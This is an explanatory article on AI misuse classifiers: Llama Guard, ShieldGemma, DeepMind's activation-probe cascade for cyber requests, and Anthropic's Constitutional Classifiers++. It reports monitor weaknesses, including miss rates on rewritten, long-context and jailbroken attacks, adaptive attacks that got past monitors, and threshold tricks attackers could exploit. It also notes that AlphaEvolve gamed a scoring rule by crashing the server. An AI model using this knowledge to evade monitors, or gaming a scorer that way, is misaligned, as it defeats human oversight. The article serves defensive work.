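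A developer can read the model's reasoning to see why it flagged something, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning may contain rules that are not in the policy. The text being judged may also contain instructions meant to mislead the classifier. OpenAI tested how the models handle conflicting instructions, but only as chat models, a use it does not recommend. In one test, a user's message tried to make the model say a phrase that higher-priority instructions forbade. The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. These results do not measure the models' accuracy as classifiers, but a developer should include similar messages when testing a classifier.

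### Llama Guard and ShieldGemma

Other companies release classifiers with a built-in list of harms. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest safeguard model. The model has 12 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, it labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe and lists the categories that an unsafe one falls into. It accepts text and images. Its 14 categories include violent crime, defamation, election misinformation and abuse of tools that run code.

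A ready-made list saves a developer from writing rules and collecting examples, but it may not match the product. For example, a medical assistant is supposed to give medical advice, but one of Meta's categories is specialised medical, legal or financial advice. In Meta's own tests, which NVIDIA reproduces, the classifier caught only 41% to 69% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 3% to 11% of the safe ones. The four tests covered answers in English, answers in other languages, and answers to prompts with one image or several. Test sets like these usually contain more difficult cases than ordinary traffic does, so the false positive rate in a real product may be much lower.

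Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* lists two generations of Google's released classifiers. The first classifies text for sexual content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech, and comes in three sizes, from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. The second, also called ShieldGemma 2, has 4 billion parameters and classifies images, so it supplements the text models.

ShieldGemma 2 also takes a written policy with each case, but it doesn't reason at length. In Google's instructions, the prompt contains the policy and a question about whether the image violates it, and the classifier's score is the probability it gives to the word "Yes". A developer who finds it too strict can raise the score at which an image counts as a violation. With gpt-oss-safeguard, which normally returns a label, the developer would have to rewrite the policy. The paper *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) criticises classifiers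 that offer only a safe or unsafe label, because products differ in how much risk they can accept.

### Comparing detection and speed

Artificial Analysis compared many of these models in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the classifiers tested. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. Each classifier judged 7,232 prompts. Of these, 5,083 came from ToxicChat, which contains real messages to a public chatbot, and 1,699 came from WildGuardTest, which combines synthetic and human-written prompts. The other 450 were the prompts in XSTest.

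No classifier was best for every purpose, because some caught more unsafe prompts but also blocked more harmless ones. Artificial Analysis recommends stricter classifiers for medical products and child safety, and more permissive ones for creative tools and consumer chat. It also advises developers to compare speed mainly among classifiers that are already accurate enough, unless a strict time limit rules out the slower ones.

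The detection ranking uses the average of the F1 scores on the three sets. Each set counts equally, so one XSTest prompt has about 11 times the weight of one ToxicChat prompt. F1 also depends on how common harmful prompts are. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones on every set. Its F1 would be 0.86 on XSTest, where 44% of the prompts are harmful, but 0.65 on ToxicChat, where about 7% are.

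To measure speed, Artificial Analysis sent each classifier 450 prompts, one at a time. It ran nearly all the classifiers on the same class of powerful chips, but had to reach OpenAI's moderation service over the internet, so that result is harder to compare. Delays may also differ in a busy product, which handles many requests at once. The comparison didn't test answers, so it can help a developer choose a classifier for prompts, but not one for stopping harmful answers as the model writes them.

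### Rare harm and false alarms

Harmful requests are far rarer in ordinary use than in any of these test sets. Suppose 10 of a service's 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful and its classifier has a false positive rate of 0.05%, the share of production traffic that Cunningham and colleagues report their 2026 system flagged. The classifier would wrongly flag about 500 of the 999,990 harmless exchanges. If it caught nine of the ten harmful ones, only 9 of its about 509 flags, or 1.8%, would be correct.

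In general, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{h(1-m)}{h(1-m) + (1-h)f}$$

where *h* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *m* the false negative rate and *f* the false positive rate. When *h* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *f*. Catching all ten harmful exchanges would raise the share of correct flags only from 1.8% to 2%. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about nine or ten of the million exchanges, a false positive rate of roughly 0.001%.

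About 98% of flags are wrong. A developer can accept that if a flag only blocks one answer, since 500 people in a million exchanges would be annoyed and could ask again, but it shouldn't close someone's account because of a single flag.

### Setting the threshold

The table shows how the threshold might trade misses for false alarms in the same million exchanges, with invented figures.

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges missed, of 10 | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
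|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 0.95 | 4 | 50 | 10.7% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 catches one more harmful exchange and adds 4,500 false alarms. That could be worthwhile if the exchange would help someone make a nerve agent, but not if it contains an insult. Choosing a threshold therefore requires a judgment about how bad each error is. Google DeepMind makes that judgment explicit by combining the errors into a single weighted score.

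Many developers set a classifier's threshold by first deciding how many false alarms they can accept. For example, a developer that will accept a false positive rate of 0.1% can score 100,000 ordinary conversations and set the threshold so that only the highest 100 scores are above it. It then measures how many known attacks score above the same threshold. A few of the 100 conversations may be harmful, so someone should read them before the developer counts them as errors. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

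Sharma and colleagues set two thresholds, because either the prompt classifier or the answer classifier could block an exchange. They tried many combinations and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. The classifiers could raise the false positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. On single WildChat messages, the rate could be no higher than 5%.

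The resulting thresholds produced 0.38% extra refusals on Anthropic's own traffic and 26% false positives on the difficult chemistry questions. A false positive rate therefore depends on who uses the classifier as well as on the classifier itself. A company that sells the same system to chemistry laboratories would have to recalibrate it on their conversations, and might be unable to keep false alarms low without letting too many attacks through.

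Estimating a low false positive rate also requires a large sample. At a rate of 0.05%, 5,000 conversations would contain two or three false alarms on average, and chance could easily double or halve that number. A developer would need about 200,000 conversations to expect 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

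## The cascade reported for Gemini

A guardrail classifier built from a language model adds to the cost of every exchange, and one as capable as the chat model could double it. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues described a cascade with which Google DeepMind tried to avoid most of this expense when detecting requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe scores every prompt, and a second language model reads only those with scores that are neither clearly low nor clearly high.

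Cyberattacks are a difficult subject for a classifier because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. A security engineer may ask how a famous break-in worked to prevent another one. Ordinary programming questions can also look similar, and they are far more common.

### What a probe reads

A language model splits a prompt into tokens and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent the token in the context of the text before it. The activations for "injection", for example, differ between a question about vaccines and one about databases.

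A probe takes these numbers as input and produces a score for the prompt. Kramár and colleagues use the activations from one layer, halfway through the model, whereas the probes in Anthropic's 2026 cascade use those from every layer. Gemini already computes these activations to answer the user, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic. Most of the team's probes contain a neural network with two layers, each 100 numbers wide. The team estimates that running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language-model classifier.

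The training set was also small, with 3,175 examples, only 41 of which were multi-turn attacks. The team used binary cross-entropy loss, as Anthropic did for its answer classifier, but with one score per prompt instead of one per token. A probe learns the activations of one model, so the developer has to train a new probe when the model changes.

### Combining the scores of a long prompt

A prompt to Gemini can be anywhere from a few tokens to about a million tokens long, and the probe has to reduce all of those tokens to one number. The activations for the team's long prompts did not fit in the training chips' memory, and including them made training 22 times as expensive, so the team wanted a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

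The simplest design is the mean linear probe:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens, *x_j* is the list of activations for token *j*, and *w* is a list of weights of the same length. The probe scores each token by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, then averages the scores.

The attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It first passes the activations through the small neural network, which turns *x_j* into a shorter list *y_j*, and then computes

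$$f_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_h \cdot y_j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_h \cdot y_j}}$$

The learned list *v_h* gives each token its score, and *q_h* determines how much that score counts. The probe has *H* such pairs, called heads, and each can respond to a different feature of the text.

MultiMax drops the average and takes the highest score for each head:

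$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

The maximum of rolling means lies between these two designs. It computes a weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. For one head, this is

$$f_{\text{roll}} = \max_{t} \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

A toy example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a probe flags any prompt that scores above 0. Ordinary tokens score −1, and tokens in a harmful passage score 5. In the weighted averages, ordinary tokens have a weight of 1 and tokens in a harmful passage have a weight of 50. The short attack below has ten harmful tokens and ten ordinary ones, and the long attack has the same ten harmful tokens among a million. The harmless prompt also has a million tokens, one of which scores 5 by chance but has a weight of 1.

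| Design | Short attack | Long attack | Long harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 4.9 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| MultiMax | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 5.0 | 5.0 | −0.4 |

In the long attack, ordinary tokens outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to one, so the plain average is almost −1. Giving each harmful token a weight of 50 barely changes that average. MultiMax catches the attack but also flags the harmless prompt because of a single token. The rolling mean dilutes that token's score by averaging it with those of its nine neighbours. If the stray token also had a weight of 50, its window would average 4.1 and the probe would raise a false alarm, so rolling windows reduce such errors but don't eliminate them.

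On attacks hidden in long prompts, the mean linear probe missed 99% and the attention probe missed 88%. MultiMax missed only 0.4%, but it wrongly flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts. The maximum of rolling means missed 3% and wrongly flagged 1.2%. Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe "overtriggers", or raises false alarms, on long prompts, but their table shows no false alarms on long harmless prompts and many missed attacks.

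When the team included long prompts in training, the attention probe missed 1.3% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. The rolling design therefore gets most of the benefit without using 22 times the resources. Ordinary attention probes did about as well as the new designs on public datasets where the training and test texts were similar, so a developer whose traffic resembles its training data may not need the new designs.

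The team also used AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs, to search for better designs. It started from a simple attention probe, tried about 2,500 variants, and found a design close to MultiMax early in the run. The final variant takes both the highest and the lowest value for each feature. Some of the apparent progress came from lucky random starting weights, and the improvement on the test data was smaller than it had appeared during the search.

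An attention probe doesn't have to reread the whole text for every new token. It can keep a running average *A* and the total of the weights so far, and update the average with

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta_{n+1}\,(v_{n+1} - A_n)$$

where *v*_{*n*+1} is the new token's score and *β*_{*n*+1} is its share of the total weight. The work grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the memory needed stays constant. The same method could score an answer while the model writes it, but the study tested probes only on prompts.

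### Nine test sets

Kramár and colleagues tested each classifier on four kinds of harmless prompt and five kinds of attack. Security experts collected and labelled the short attacks, along with harmless security questions that look like them. The team generated other sets of multi-turn conversations, either half-disguised or fully harmless. It made long prompts by surrounding short requests with open-source code, and the long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. It made the last two sets by applying published jailbreaks to the short attacks or having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite them.

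No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The team also tried to make the test data different in kind from the training data. For ordinary traffic, it trained on prompts from one Google product and tested on coding prompts from another. It removed 1,711 of its 2,147 long attacks from the clean test because they used requests that also appeared in the training data. The team trained the probes without any long prompts, published jailbreaks or rewritten attacks.

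The team chose each probe's threshold using the validation set, which contained only short attacks and short ordinary prompts. It also trained each design 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the version that did best on that set. Selecting the best version this way typically lowered the test error by 0.3 percentage points, while switching from the mean linear probe to the best design lowered it by nearly 4 points.

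The prompted classifiers were Gemini models with a fixed instruction to identify harmful cyber requests. They return a decision without a score, so the team couldn't tune a threshold for them as it did for the probes. The team tried eight other instructions on Gemini, but none reduced both false positives and false negatives.

### What each classifier missed

The table compares the mean linear probe, the rolling-means probe that the team selected for further work, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted classifier. The first four rows give false positive rates and the next five give false negative rates.

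| Test set | Similar examples in training? | Mean linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: short coding prompts | Yes | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless: long coding prompts | No | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless: short security questions | Yes | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless: security conversations | Yes | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Attacks: short | Yes | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
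| Attacks: long | No | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks: multi-turn | Yes | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks: published jailbreaks | No | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks: rewritten | No | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Weighted error | | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The selected probe and Flash missed the same share of short attacks but differed in which kinds they missed. Flash missed more than three times as many published jailbreaks as the probe, but half as many rewritten attacks. This may be because many published jailbreaks leave the wording of the request largely intact, while a rewrite changes it. The probe also missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, which is less surprising because its training data included few of them.

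As a classifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more attacks than the smaller Flash in all five attack sets, but it raised fewer false alarms in all four harmless sets. Pro missed 34% of the rewritten attacks. Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three models, missed 55% of the long attacks.

None of these classifiers would stop a determined attacker, and the team says its techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. AlphaEvolve improved the instructions for the model that wrote the attacks, which raised that model's success rate per attempt from 20% to 26%. An attack succeeded if it got past the monitor and obtained an answer at least as harmful as the one a helpful-only model gave to the original request. In early runs, the scoring program also counted a missing answer as a success, and AlphaEvolve exploited this by making the attacks so long that they crashed the server. The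 team then changed the rule.

The false positive rates are also high for a product with heavy traffic. At 0.7%, the selected probe acting alone would block 7,000 of every million harmless requests. The test used only coding prompts, which resemble security questions more than most chat does, so the rate across all users may be lower. Even so, Flash's lower rate on these prompts is a good reason to have it check the probe's uncertain cases.

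### The weighted error

To rank the classifiers, Kramár and colleagues combine the nine error rates into one number. False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2. False alarms on ordinary prompts count most because attacks are rare in real traffic. False alarms on security questions count little because the team considers an occasional one acceptable.

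The formula in the paper gives each of the nine test sets its own weight, which would make Flash's error about 3.1%. The 2.04% in the table comes from averaging within each of the three groups first. Flash missed 11.5% of attacks on average and wrongly flagged 16.9% of the security questions and 0.5% of the ordinary prompts, so its error is

$$\frac{5 \times 11.5 + 2 \times 16.9 + 50 \times 0.5}{5 + 2 + 50} \approx 2.04\%$$

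An appendix gives the results for a weighting the team had used earlier, in which missed attacks have a weight of 1. The same calculation reproduces Flash's score under that weighting. The probes' thresholds also change, because the team chose them to minimise the weighted error.

| Classifier | Error with misses weighted 5 | Error with misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1.32% |
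| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.94% |
| AlphaEvolve's final probe | 2.53% | 0.96% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.88% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 0.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.71% | 1.78% |
| Mean linear probe | 6.18% | 1.63% |

With the earlier weighting, the selected probe ranks first and Flash ranks below most of the probes. But an attention probe that misses 92% of long attacks does as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a mean linear probe that misses every long attack does better than Flash-Lite. The team abandoned this weighting because it led to very high false negative rates.

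This may explain why parts of the paper claim more for the probes than its main table supports. According to one caption, the probes perform better than language models, and the text describes a variant of the rolling probe as outperforming all the language models tested. In the main table, that variant has an error of 2.50%, which is higher than the error for either Flash or Pro. Elsewhere the paper describes the best probes as comparable to Flash and Pro at a fraction of the cost, which the table supports better.

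The gap between 2.64% and 2.04% is uncertain. The selected probe flagged about ten of the 812 long harmless prompts in the test set, and Flash flagged about six. Because ordinary traffic is weighted heavily, that difference of about four prompts accounts for roughly a third of the gap. The rates for harmless security conversations are all consistent with a test set of only 61 conversations, in which the difference between Flash and the probe would be five conversations.

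The published 95% confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap, and they measure different sources of variation. Flash's interval shows how much the result could vary because the test set is limited. A probe's interval shows how much the result could vary if the team trained another 100 versions and picked the best, but it doesn't account for the size of the test set. There is much stronger evidence that the selected probe beats the older linear and attention designs. When the team repeatedly resampled its training runs, the selected probe had a lower error than the ordinary attention probe more than 99% of the time, but it beat AlphaEvolve's final design only about half the time.

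### A rule with two thresholds

A probe that acts alone has one threshold, and its decisions are least reliable for scores close to it. The cascade has two thresholds and sends everything between them to Gemini. For a prompt with probe score *s*, the rule is

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } s \leq \tau_1 \\ \text{follow Gemini's decision} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s \geq \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

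Suppose *τ*₁ is −2 and *τ*₂ is 3. A request to sort a list of names scores −6, and the system allows it. A request to break into a named hospital's network scores 5, and the system flags it. A request to find the security flaws in a login page scores 0.5, so Gemini classifies it.

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start from a system in which Gemini reads every prompt. They then gradually let the probe decide the prompts with the most extreme scores, allowing the lowest and flagging the highest. At each step they make whichever change adds the least error per Gemini call saved.

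In an example with 1,000 prompts, Gemini initially classifies all of them. If the probe flags the 40 highest-scoring prompts instead, the system makes two fewer errors, because Gemini would have missed two of these attacks. Letting the probe allow the 700 lowest-scoring prompts doesn't change the number of errors and leaves Gemini with 260 prompts. Letting it allow the next 200 as well adds one error and leaves Gemini with 60. Both settings are more accurate and cheaper than using Gemini for every prompt, and the developer can choose the first for accuracy or the second for lower cost.

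A cascade can be more accurate than either of its parts because it escalates only the prompts on which the probe is uncertain. Flash can then correct the probe where it is weak, while the probe still decides the prompts it handles well. If the selected probe instead sent a random 8% of prompts to Flash, the weighted error would be about 2.59%, barely below the probe's own 2.64%. The team's charts show that the selected probe and Flash together had a lower error than Flash alone. Flash was also a better partner for the probe than Pro at every level of cost, even though the team left out the cost of Pro's reasoning. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model increased the error.

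Gemini never receives prompts that score below the lower threshold, *τ*₁, so it cannot catch attacks among them, even those it would easily have recognised. This is a particular concern for rewritten attacks, because the selected probe missed 42% of them when used alone. Lowering *τ*₁ would send more of these attacks to Gemini, along with many harmless prompts.

A developer with a fixed budget could also switch at random between two pairs of thresholds to get an average cost between those of the two pairs. The most accurate setting doesn't require random switching, and the team advises caution because an attacker could resend the same prompt until the system used the more lenient pair.

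### What the cascade costs

If *c_p* is the cost of running the probe on a prompt, *c_g* the cost of having Gemini read it, and *d* the share of prompts escalated, the average cost per prompt is

$$C = c_p + d\,c_g$$

Suppose a Gemini check costs a tenth of a cent and the probe costs a ten-thousandth of that. These prices are invented, but their ratio comes from the paper. For a million prompts, the costs are as follows.

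| Setup | Prompts that Gemini reads | Total cost | Share of the full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini reads everything | 1,000,000 | $1,000.00 | 1 |
| Cascade, 8% escalated | 80,000 | $80.10 | About 1/12 |
| Cascade, 3% escalated | 30,000 | $30.10 | About 1/33 |
| Cascade, 2% escalated | 20,000 | $20.10 | About 1/50 |

The probe costs ten cents in every case, so the cascade's cost depends almost entirely on how often it escalates. The paper is inconsistent about this rate. The caption of its main chart gives 8%, but an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. The introduction describes a cascade that outperforms Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, which would correspond to an escalation rate of about 2% if all prompts cost the same.

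These figures may describe different settings. As in the example with 1,000 prompts, the most accurate setting can cost more than another that still beats Gemini alone. Prompt length may also matter. A million-token prompt costs far more to check than a short one, so a cascade that escalates mainly short prompts would cost less than its escalation rate suggests. Saying that the cascade cuts the cost of checking by a factor of at least ten is safer than combining the 8% and the 1/50 into a single result.

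The team drew its cost curves by trying thresholds on the test data, so the best point on a curve makes the cascade look slightly better than it would on new data. The team considers this harmless because it varied only one quantity. In real use, the escalation rate would also depend on the traffic, as false positive rates do.

### From the study to the product

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the cyber-misuse probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. They do not say which design Google chose, where it set the thresholds, or whether a language model rereads the uncertain prompts. The 2.64% and 8% figures come from a study on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may not apply to the deployed system. The study does not cover classifiers that check the model's answers, which it leaves for future work.

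Google disclosed somewhat more in October 2026 with the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. The section on safeguards that run during use begins on page 9 of Google DeepMind's report and ends by page 10. According to thezvi, it lists

- prompted classifiers, including some that Google has trained further for the task;
- "introspection probes";
- regular expressions and YARA rules, which search for fixed patterns (security teams commonly use YARA rules to recognise malware);
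- embedding classifiers, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and classify that;
- monitors that read the model's chain of thought.

According to the newsletter, Google keeps the details vague to protect trade secrets. The introspection probes are presumably the kind used in the study, since the Google group that worked with the DeepMind team to put probes into Gemini is called Gemini Introspection. A list with both probes and prompted classifiers is consistent with a cascade, but it doesn't show whether one feeds the other.

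Press accounts suggest the order in which these safeguards act. Punto Informatico describes three layers against jailbreaks in Gemini 4 Argon: the system analyses the request and the conversation so far, components inside the model check for harmful inputs that seem innocent, and a monitor tracks the model's reasoning and can end the conversation. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that the monitors also track the model's actions and stop it when necessary, but that trusted defenders get a version without the cyber guardrails.

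Monitoring the model's reasoning can catch a planned attack that began with a harmless-looking prompt. Google DeepMind's report also evaluates how well the safeguards cover cybersecurity and CBRN requests.

### Filters that developers can see

According to Google's developer documentation, *Understand and configure safety settings*, every Gemini model comes with fixed protections against the most serious harms, including cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and the exploitation of children. They cover all prompts and responses, and developers can't turn them off. Google Cloud's *process blocked responses* explains that when a filter blocks a prompt, the developer's program receives a reason.

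Other pages describe the fixed protections differently. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* lists child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text as the content covered by filters that developers can't adjust. A separate Google Cloud page lists child sexual abuse material and personal information. The pages may describe different products or different parts of the same system. A developer who needs protection against cyberattacks shouldn't rely on the broadest of the three descriptions without testing it.

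Developers can add filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Google Cloud's overview says these work only on responses, and Google's *Safety settings* says they are off by default because the model's own training is enough for most uses. Each filter estimates how likely a text is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* says the default method blocks a response if either estimate reaches the developer's chosen level. For example, an ambiguous sentence that might be a death threat could have a low probability of harm but a high severity. The default method would block it at the "high" setting, while the alternative, which uses only probability, would let it through.

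Google Cloud describes these filters as robust against jailbreaks because they are independent of the model. Independence helps because text that gets the chat model to answer may not affect a separate filter. But it doesn't guarantee robustness, since Anthropic's bounty participants got past classifiers that were also separate from the chat model.

Developers can enforce their own rules by paying for a second call to Gemini, which acts as a prompted classifier for inputs, outputs or both. Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* recommends Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for this because it is cheap and fast. The sample instruction tells the model to label an input safe if it is unsure, whereas DeepMind's cascade sends uncertain cases to a more capable classifier.

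In its overview, Google Cloud describes the risk of missed harm with this method as "extremely rare false negatives". That is hard to reconcile with the DeepMind study, in which Flash-Lite missed 11% of plain, short requests for help with cyberattacks and 42% of rewritten ones. Most developers will be filtering for simpler things, such as insults or off-topic questions, and may see far fewer misses. For topics as close to legitimate work as cybersecurity, they would need to measure the false negative rate on their own examples.

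## Two-stage classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI use two-stage systems that check both prompts and the chat model's answers, whereas DeepMind tested its cascade only on prompts. Cunningham and colleagues described Anthropic's system, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and replaces the Constitutional Classifiers of 2025, which used one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

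### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Further red teaming showed that judging the prompt and the answer separately missed some harmful exchanges, because each text can look harmless on its own. For example, a list of weights and temperatures could be for making a cake or an explosive, and the prompt usually shows which. Anthropic addressed this with the exchange classifier, which first scores the prompt alone. Then, while the chat model writes, it reads the answer a few tokens at a time and judges each part in the context of the whole conversation.

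The classifier stores its computation on the earlier text, so it doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for every new batch of tokens. The team used the existing prompt classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, without special training and found that it worked well when given the answer too.

The new system still took about 50% more compute to run than the old one, because a Haiku-sized model now read everything. The old system had used a smaller model to read answers.

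In Anthropic's bounty, participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities (attacks that work on more than five of the eight questions) in 695,000 queries to the older design. Four worked on all eight questions, and the participants who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours. The exchange classifier had two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. One worked on all eight questions and took 100 hours to find.

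### A small classifier in front of a large one

The team trained two new exchange classifiers to reduce the cost. The larger one is a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller one is an internal model that costs about a third as much to run. The smaller classifier reads every exchange and escalates about 10% to the larger one.

A flag from the small classifier leads only to a second check, so the team could set the classifier's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's internal red-teaming data. That threshold would be unworkable if every flag led to a refusal, because no product could refuse 10% of its traffic.

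If the large classifier costs *c* per exchange, the cascade costs

$$C = \frac{c}{3} + 0.10\,c \approx 0.43\,c$$

The small classifier accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or 77%. Halving the share of traffic it escalates would cut the total by about 12%, while halving the small classifier's 0.33 would cut it by 38%.

Anthropic reports that this cascade needed 5.4 times less computing power than the single exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from the updated large classifier, which already needed three times less computing power than its predecessor, partly because of more efficient software. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. The formula predicts 2.3, so the published figures are slightly inconsistent, perhaps because of rounding.

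Using two stages didn't noticeably weaken the defence. Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone.

### A probe that judges unfinished answers

The first stage accounted for most of the remaining computation, so the team replaced its small classifier with a linear probe. Cunningham and colleagues give an example using Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

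After each token, the probe computes a score

$$z_t = w \cdot \psi_t + b$$

where *ψ_t* is the list of activations from all the model's layers at token *t*, and *w* and *b* are learned. A positive score means that the exchange is more likely to be harmful than not. Using every layer worked best, with about 1.4% of attack attempts succeeding in a test on recorded attacks.

DeepMind's probes score a finished prompt once, while Anthropic's probe has to give a useful score at every point in an answer. Because a single high score can end the answer, Anthropic's team made two changes to the probe's training.

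The first is smoothing. During training, the system averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

A single stray token then rarely causes a false alarm, as with DeepMind's rolling windows. Shorter and much longer windows both did worse. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

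The second change concerns the loss. As in the 2025 answer classifier, every token carries the label of the whole exchange. If half the exchanges with the same harmless opening turn out to be harmful, an ordinary loss pushes the score for that opening towards a 50% probability of harm. The team instead used

$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\text{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_k e^{\bar z_k}}$$

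where *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, BCE is the binary cross-entropy loss from the 2025 classifier, and *σ* turns a score into a probability. The weights *w_t*, known as softmax weights, are largest where the probe is most confident that the exchange is harmful. The table compares this loss with a plain average for three invented answers, each with smoothed scores at three points.

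| Answer | Scores | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and the probe notices at the end | −4, −4, 3 | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless, with a false alarm at the end | −4, −4, 3 | 1.03 | 3.04 |
| Harmful, and the probe never notices | −4, −4, −4 | 4.02 | 4.02 |

In the first row, equal weights penalize the probe for failing to predict where a harmless opening would lead. The softmax weights put 99.8% of the emphasis on the last point, where the probe was right. In the second row, the false alarm would have cut off a harmless answer, and softmax weights make the loss about three times as high as equal weights do. Giving everything a low score doesn't avoid the penalty, because the weights always add up to 1.

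Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining them worked best. The combination also did better than the 2025 answer classifier's method, which gradually replaced each score with the highest score so far.

The team compared the probe with the two separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. They set each of the three to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe stopped more attacks than the small classifier and almost as many as the one based on Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless science questions, so blocking answers on its score alone would annoy scientists. The team also counted an attack as stopped if the flag came at any point in the answer, even after harmful text, so the test may understate how many attacks succeed.

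### Why two scores are better than one

In the final system, the probe follows every exchange as Claude writes. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

This differs from DeepMind's cascade, in which Gemini's decision replaces the probe's. Suppose Anthropic's system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0. A chemistry student's question gets 2 from the probe and −5 from the classifier, for a final score of −1.15, so the answer continues. A disguised request for a weapon gets 3 from the probe and −1 from the classifier, for a final score of 1.2, so the system blocks it, although the classifier alone would have let it through.

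Combining scores helps only if the two classifiers make mistakes on different exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues checked this by having each classifier rank the recorded attacks from least to most harmful. The rankings from the two separate classifiers were more alike than those from the probe and the Haiku classifier.

A likely reason is that the separate classifiers are both language models reading the same text. The probe learned from similar examples, but it reads the chat model's activations as that model writes its answer. A disguised request may confuse a classifier that sees only the text, while the chat model has to work out what the request means before it can answer usefully. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. The rankings show that the probe and the classifier disagree in useful ways, but they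 don't establish this explanation.

On the recorded attacks, the probe and the Haiku classifier together did much better than either alone, and also beat the pair of separate classifiers, which takes more compute to run. The team chose the best weights for each pair on the test attacks themselves, so the results look slightly better than they would on new attacks. This probably matters little for the probe and the Haiku classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well.

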